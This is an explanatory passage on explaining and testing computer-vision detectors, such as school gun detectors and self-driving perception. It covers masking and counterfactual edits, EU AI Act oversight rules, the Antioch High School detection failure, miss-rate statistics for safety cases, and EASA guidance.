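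Searching for similar cases can be faster. In the 2022 bird study, Nguyen and colleagues also timed their classifiers on ImageNet. Finding the nearest of 1.2 million training pictures took about 0.02 seconds per photograph, with the embeddings computed in advance. Comparing patches took another 10.6 seconds. Results from the quick search made people more likely to accept wrong bird labels. Adding the patch comparison helped them catch errors, but it is slow for someone monitoring a queue of alerts.

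These explanations may not help a reviewer decide whether an alarm is real, which is a bigger objection to putting them on an alert screen than their speed. Suppose the software fills the detector's box with background from an empty frame and the alarm stops. The reviewer learns that the alarm depended on what was in the box, but not whether the object was a gun. An enlarged view of the object and the few seconds of video before the alarm might help more, although none of these studies tested that.

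An investigator working after the event has time to use every method in the table, and she wants to know which parts of the image triggered the alarm, which masking can show. If she finds that foil bags held in a particular grip often raise alarms, the vendor can retrain the detector and the centre can warn its monitors about them. Monitors can then benefit from fewer false alarms or better training, without seeing a heat map that might sway their judgement.

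### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act is one of the few laws that address both human review and explanation, though it doesn't apply to the schools in Maryland and Florida or to a London station. Its two relevant articles apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

Article 14 requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override it, and stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. For remote biometric identification, which includes matching passers-by against a watchlist, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration and border authorities where it would be disproportionate.

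The two-person rule helps most if the reviewers make different mistakes. If each accepts 21 percent of false matches independently, both will accept about 4 percent. If the same lookalikes fool everyone, the figure stays close to 21 percent. Showing both reviewers the same persuasive explanation would make their mistakes more alike.

Article 86 lets people affected by a decision that an organisation bases on a high-risk system's output ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most uses listed in the Act's Annex III but not critical infrastructure, and other laws can restrict it.

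Annex III includes remote biometric identification, certain police uses such as assessing the risk that someone will offend, and software that monitors exams for cheating. It doesn't list gun detection, so a detector that recognises objects but doesn't identify people probably falls outside both articles, even in a school. Airport screening equipment comes under separate aviation-security rules, so Article 14 doesn't apply to it directly. A face-recognition watchlist in a shop or stadium would be covered, if other law allows it.

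The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to the uses in Annex III, including watchlists, and the later one to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the high-risk duties, so it is less clear whether the right to an explanation is also delayed.

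A masking result alone probably wouldn't satisfy Article 86. Suppose security staff remove a woman from a stadium after a false match, and masking shows that the match depended on her glasses. That explains part of the system's role. She would still need to know that the system matched her to someone on a watchlist, how the score compared with the threshold, who confirmed the match, and what else the staff relied on in removing her. At Kenwood, the most important fact to include would have been that staff had already cancelled the alert.

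The article doesn't prescribe a technical method either, so an organisation might satisfy it without masking anything. Masking would be most useful when the organisation gives a testable reason. If the stadium says the match was based on the shape of the woman's face, but covering her glasses cancels the match, the explanation is at best incomplete. Under Article 14, a heat map could count as a tool for interpreting the output, but a provider should first test whether it makes reviewers accept more false matches.

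## Missed threats and safety-critical vision

A detector can also fail by staying silent. If someone carries a gun past a camera and the score stays below the threshold, there is no alarm to cancel. The investigator needs a changed frame with

f(x′) ≥ t

instead of f(x′) < t, and this is a harder search. An alarm frame with four outlined regions has only 15 combinations to mask, but there is no end to the things she could add to a frame that raised no alarm. Pasting in a large, sharp picture of a pistol would probably set off the alarm, and it would explain nothing about the gun that the detector missed. She has to keep the same gun in the same hand and change whatever might have made it hard to recognise.

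In this invented example, a corridor camera records a real pistol partly covered by a sleeve. The pistol scores 0.42, below the threshold of 0.80. An analyst makes five changes, one at a time, and repeats each with a phone in place of the gun as a control.

| Change to the frame | Score with the gun | Score with a phone instead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Sleeve moved off the barrel | 0.84 | 0.15 |
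| Corridor brightened | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Hand and object enlarged by half | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Object turned side-on | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| Motion blur removed | 0.55 | 0.14 |

Four of the changes would have raised the alarm. But in the brighter corridor the phone raises it too, so that edit may only have made the detector more likely to report any held object. The sleeve, the small size and the angle are better explanations for the miss. Correcting any one of them would have prevented it, so none of them is the only cause. It makes sense to list first whichever one somebody can act on. Here that is the small size, because the school can move a camera closer but can't control the angle at which a gunman holds his weapon.

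Moving the sleeve also has two effects, since it removes cloth and reveals the barrel. *What is Missing?* (2026) shows a similar ambiguity when it applies Goyal and colleagues' exchange of regions to a toy network. The exchange highlighted a green patch but didn't show whether the decision relied on the patch being present, being absent, or both. The investigator can separate the sleeve's two effects by greying it out without restoring the barrel. If the score stays near 0.42, hiding the barrel affected the score and the cloth itself didn't.

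Masking can explain a miss directly if a region of the frame is lowering the score. *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search* (2024) looked for such regions in pictures where Grounding DINO, a detector that searches for objects named in a text prompt, had missed or mislabelled an object. In its examples of mislabelled objects, the surrounding background interfered with the decision.

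A written reason for a miss needs the same testing as a written reason for an alarm. *VISLIX* (2025) presents a tool that checks vision models and gives written reasons for individual errors. For a small brown dog that a detector missed, it lists a wooden object in front of the dog, the dog's partly hidden body, dark lighting and a close-up view of the face. Any of these could be right, and editing the image could test each one. The paper marks some of its explanations as obviously incorrect.

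### Where the gun was lost

All of this assumes that the gun was in the picture and the classifier gave it a low score. A gun can also go unreported because no camera running the software had it in view, or because the detector found it but a later step discarded the detection.

| Failure | What to examine |
|---|---|
| Out of view | Camera positions, and footage from cameras without the software |
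| Visible but scored low | Edited versions of the frame |
| Detected, then filtered out | Logs, filter settings and reviewers' decisions |

The earlier rule requires three consecutive frames scoring at least 0.80, so scores of 0.86, 0.84, 0.71, 0.88 and 0.83 raise no alarm, even though the detector recognised the gun in four of the five frames. Editing the third frame would show why its score dipped, but the system would also have raised the alarm if the rule had required any three frames out of five. A threat can also be missed because a human reviewer cancels a correct alert, which editing the image cannot explain.

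Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022), in *What's in the Black Box?*, traced missed objects through the steps of two detectors, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, Faster R-CNN missed 28.8 percent of 36,335 objects and RetinaNet missed 32.7 percent. For each miss, the researchers checked whether any candidate box covered the object, whether the detector then moved the box off it, and what scores the remaining boxes received.

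| Where the detector lost the object | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|
| No candidate box covered it | 20.0% | 5.9% |
| The detector moved the box off it | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Scored as background | 58.2% | 77.9% |
| Scored as another class | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| Correct box removed as a duplicate | 7.1% | 6.6% |

The case in the first row is hard to investigate because, without a candidate box, the gun has no score to follow. In the last row's case, a system that reacts to any gun box would still raise the alarm. Detectors remove a box as a duplicate when it overlaps a higher-scoring box of the same class, so the better-placed gun box is removed but a worse-placed one with a higher score remains.

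These causes are hard to tell apart from a detector's output alone. Miller and colleagues found that when a detector reported a badly placed box, the cause was usually the classifier rather than trouble locating the object. An investigator should therefore ask the vendor for the scores of every candidate box that overlapped the gun, before any filtering.

### Antioch High School, January 2025

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. He fired ten shots in 17 seconds, killed a 16-year-old student, wounded another and then killed himself, according to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*. The school had the same Omnilert gun detection system as Kenwood High School, and the system raised no alarm before or during the shooting.

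The district and the company gave different reasons why the system did not detect the pistol. A district spokesman said that the shooter was too far away, as Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School* (2025) reported the next day. Omnilert's chief executive said that the gun was not visible and that this was "not a case of the firearm not being recognized", according to Gizmodo's *School's AI gun detector failed to detect gun in Nashville school shooting*. Musa, in *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school*, adds that the student may not have brandished the gun long enough to trigger an alert.

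These would be three different failures. A gun outside the picture has no score, a gun too far away may score low, and a gun that appears too briefly may pass the threshold in fewer frames than the alarm rule requires.

Omnilert gave more detail after a wounded student sued it. The company wrote in a statement, printed in full in WPLN News' *He survived the Antioch High shooting*, that the district had put the software on about a quarter of the school's cameras. It added that only one of those was in the cafeteria, and that it pointed at a different part of the room. If that is right, masking parts of that camera's frames could not reveal why the system missed the gun, because the gun wasn't in them. Omnilert is a defendant and its account places responsibility on the district's choice of cameras, so the footage would be better evidence.

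The company also points out that the same cafeteria camera later detected police officers' guns. This shows that the software was running, but it doesn't settle whether the student's gun was out of view or merely too far away, because an officer's gun close to the camera could have raised an alarm in either case.

Someone with the recordings could settle most of this. The first step is to watch the cafeteria camera's footage and check whether the pistol ever appears. If it does, distance becomes testable. A camera with a 90-degree field of view covers a width of 2d metres at a distance of d metres, so a pistol 0.2 metres long, held side-on, spans

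(0.2 / 2d) × 1,920 = 192/d pixels

in a frame 1,920 pixels wide. That is 38 pixels at 5 metres and fewer than 10 at 20 metres. If the software shrinks the frame to a width of 640, they become 13 and 3. Staff could carry a replica past the camera at measured distances in an empty building and record where the score falls below the threshold.

The second step is to run the same version of the detector on recordings from the cameras that didn't have it. An alarm there would support the claim that coverage was the problem, though it wouldn't prove that better coverage would have saved anyone. Omnilert believes the student kept the pistol hidden until the shooting. The shooting took 17 seconds, and the chief executive told Musa that the system usually starts an emergency response within 20 seconds of detecting a weapon.

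The lawsuit, filed on 1 May 2026, also names the company that installed the system, according to NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company*. It quotes the district spokesman's remark that the shooter "wasn't close enough to get an accurate read". Omnilert had not yet answered in court when WPLN News reported on the case.

### Which parts of the road affect the steering

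A driving system can also miss a threat, by failing to brake for a pedestrian or a stopped car. Driving researchers have published more tests of what such decisions depend on than security vendors have.

Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, trained a network to predict steering from a front camera. They used about 16 hours of driving from three datasets, or more than 1.2 million frames. The system shrinks each frame to 80 by 160 pixels and converts it into a grid of 200 positions. An *attention* step then gives each position a weight, and the weights add up to 1. A map of these weights looks like an explanation because it highlights lane markings, guardrails and cars ahead.

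They then checked the map by masking:

1. Pick 500 random points per frame, more of them where the attention weights are high.
2. Group nearby points, across space and time, into separate regions.
3. Set all the pixels inside one region to zero and rerun the network.
4. Keep the region on the map only if its removal makes the steering prediction worse.

On the two datasets with reported figures for this, 62 and 58 percent of the attended regions had no such effect. More than half of the regions an attention map highlighted were therefore misleading as an explanation of the steering. The attention step had little effect on accuracy. Average steering errors on the three test sets were 2.44 to 2.56, 1.18 to 1.25 and 4.15 to 4.19 degrees, compared with 2.54, 1.27 and 4.12 for a similar network without it.

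Some of the discarded regions may have affected the network's steering. Kim and Canny masked one region at a time, so the test would miss cases where either of two regions is enough to steer by, such as the left and right lane markings. It also measures the prediction's error relative to the human driver's steering, rather than how much the mask changes the prediction. If the driver steered straight ahead and a mask moved the prediction from 2 degrees left to 2 degrees right, the prediction would change by 4 degrees but the error would stay the same. The footage was mostly of motorways by day in clear weather, and the network only steered, so the results provide little evidence about braking for pedestrians.

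### Editing the objects in a street scene

Zemni, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *OCTET*, change the scene instead of covering parts of it. Their image generator represents a street as 40 "blobs", most of which correspond to an object or a piece of the background. Each blob k has five numbers φₖ for its position, size, shape and angle, and a list ψₖ for its appearance. Given a driving model M and a desired decision y, the method looks for the blob values z that minimise

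decision loss(M(G(z)), y) + λ Σ (|φₖ − φₖ⁰| + |ψₖ − ψₖ⁰|),

where G turns the blobs into a picture and the values marked ⁰ reproduce the original scene. The first term pushes the model towards y, and the second favours changing few objects. Because a blob can be switched on or off, the search can add a car that wasn't there, which masking can't do.

The model under study made four yes-or-no decisions about whether the car could move forward, stop, turn left or turn right. The edits changed the answer in about 80 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the decision and on λ. However, the edits start from the generator's reconstruction of the scene, not from the camera's pixels. The search is designed to keep the model's responses to the two similar, but it is safer to run the model on the unedited reconstruction first.

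In one missed threat described by Zemni and colleagues, the model didn't choose "stop" even though the car in front seemed to have its brake lights on. When they allowed changes only to that car, the decision became "stop" once the car was closer and its brake lights stood out more. When they allowed changes to other cars instead, adding brake lights to another vehicle also produced "stop". They call this last result unexpected and suggest that it could warrant further investigation of the model.

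They also tested whether such pictures help people. They trained a "turn right" classifier with a deliberate flaw, so that cars on the left could affect its answer as well as cars on the right. Forty people studied examples of its decisions, and half of them also saw edited scenes. Those who saw the edits later predicted the classifier's answers to new scenes correctly 70 percent of the time, compared with 52.5 percent for the others. When asked what they had understood about the model, 65 percent of those who saw the edits used the word "left", compared with none of the others. Counting a word is a rough measure, and about a third of the people who saw the edits still didn't mention the flaw.

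### From single edits to test sets

The generator is often the weak point. *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) changed a model's decision from "stop" to "move" by removing red lights and adding motion blur. This suggests that the model might treat blur as a sign of moving traffic. But the edit made both changes at once, and the method altered most of each image, so the effect of blur needs to be tested separately.

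More recent work uses instruction-following image editors, which make it practical to edit hundreds of scenes. *SparseWAM* (2026) removes the vehicle ahead, inserts a pedestrian, turns day into night or adds heavy rain, with 400 pairs of original and edited images for each change. It removes vehicles only where one is 5 to 30 metres ahead in the same lane, and inserts pedestrians only where the road is clear for 40 metres. The method rejected 1.82 percent of the initial edits. The right response to an inserted pedestrian is fairly obvious, but the response to rain is harder to score because a careful driver would slow down even with every car in the same place.

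*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) uses a similar pipeline to trace the effects of an image edit through the network. A vision-language model proposes at most one change per scene from a fixed list, and an image editor makes it. A sparse autoencoder, which splits the network's internal values into separate features, then records how much each feature changed. This could help a developer find where the network loses information about a pedestrian, although a changed feature matters only if the planned route also changes.

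Two other projects concern what happens after the first decision. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) generates alternative routes for the car if the scene were changed, for use as reference answers. *CounterScene* (2026) changes how another vehicle behaves. In one recorded scene, it makes a vehicle follow more closely, which causes a realistic rear-end crash. Its tests are *closed-loop*, meaning that the driving system's actions affect what happens next, which a single edited picture can't reproduce.

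### Three hundred trials without a miss

Engineers usually justify the use of a dangerous machine with a *safety case*, an argument backed by evidence that the machine is safe enough for a stated purpose in stated conditions. An explanation of one decision provides only a small part of that argument.

It doesn't give the error rate, for a start. Suppose a gun detector finds the gun in all of 300 independent trials that represent the conditions of use. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that to 0.05 gives

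p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099,

so at 95 percent confidence the detector could still miss about 1 gun in 100. Getting the limit down to 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 trials without a miss. Explaining each of the 300 successes, however faithfully, doesn't add a trial.

Trials that are both independent and representative are hard to obtain. Ten seconds of video at 30 frames per second contains 300 frames, but they all show the same gun in the same hand, so they are closer to one trial than to 300. If 300 trials are split evenly across six conditions, such as day, dusk and rain, each condition has only 50, and the limit for each rises to 5.8 percent.

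Vendors' public figures don't fill this gap. ZeroEyes told Undark that it had identified more than 1,000 real and fake guns, but calculating a miss rate also requires the number of guns its cameras recorded and its software missed. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told the magazine that firearm detection algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint but that nobody yet knows how well they work in the real world.

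Untested conditions are a separate problem because the reason for a miss can change with the setting. Miller and colleagues took detectors trained on COCO and ran them on pictures of a person turning objects in front of a robot. Confusion with another class accounted for about 56 percent of Faster R-CNN's misses there, compared with 12 percent on COCO. Most of the COCO misses came from confusion with the background, so someone who had explained a hundred of them would have expected the same in the robot pictures.

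A detector also feeds other software. In a car, a *tracker* carries an object's position from frame to frame, so a miss in one frame may do no harm. If a detector missed a pedestrian in 10 percent of frames at random, 15 misses in a row would almost never happen. But a shadow that hides the pedestrian in one frame probably hides him in the next 14 too. In that half-second, a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 7 metres. The controller may then brake late or swerve, which changes the next picture. An explanation of one frame doesn't show how long the misses last or how the car responds to them.

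### Using explanations to decide what to test

A safety case is only as good as its tests, and explanations can show engineers what to test. But a single surprising edit doesn't show how often a fault occurs. To measure that for the brake lights in *OCTET*, an engineer could take 400 scenes in which the model doesn't choose "stop", add lit brake lights to a car parked at the roadside, and count how often the decision changes. If it changes in 60 of them, the rate is 15 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 12 to 19 percent. The developers can repeat the count after retraining.

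Masking can also reveal a flaw in the trials that might otherwise go unnoticed. Suppose all 300 successful trials used replica pistols with orange tips, and covering the tip stops the alarm in most of them. The 1 percent limit was calculated correctly, but it applies only to orange-tipped replicas.

Tests built this way are good for finding faults but poor for estimating how often they occur. *CounterScene* is designed to produce crashes, and *CausalDriveBench* is weighted towards hypothetical changes that alter the car's route, so a 15 percent failure rate on such scenes could correspond to almost any failure rate on the road.

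### What the European aviation regulator asks for

*EASA Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a 2026 paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), puts explanations and evidence of safety under different headings. Under "transparency and explainability", the agency asks for the information that users, organisations and authorities need to understand a system's intended function and limits. The evidence that the system works safely comes under "AI assurance", which covers testing, robustness, data quality, monitoring in service and a clear link to the aviation safety assessment, all within the conditions for which the developer declares the system suitable. The agency adds that its themes are most useful together, rather than as separate checklists.

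An earlier report, EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II*, similarly covers explainability separately from its safety assessment. The safety assessment deals with out-of-distribution inputs, uncertainty and how a neural network works with conventional filtering and tracking. One of the report's main examples is a system that uses a camera to detect other aircraft, where a missed detection could lead to a collision.

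Most of this is still guidance or proposal. EASA's concept paper on machine learning is in its second issue. In November 2025 the agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it presents as a response to the EU's AI Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the specifications cover systems that assist people or work with them as a team. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation, the article reports.

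None of these documents governs a school's cameras, but the same division of labour would suit a school. Edited frames and staged trials together could show, for example, that the detector stops recognising pistols beyond 12 metres, which the school would need to know before deciding where to put cameras. It would still need to know how often the detector misses pistols within 12 metres. Showing staff a heat map could make them more likely to accept a wrong answer.
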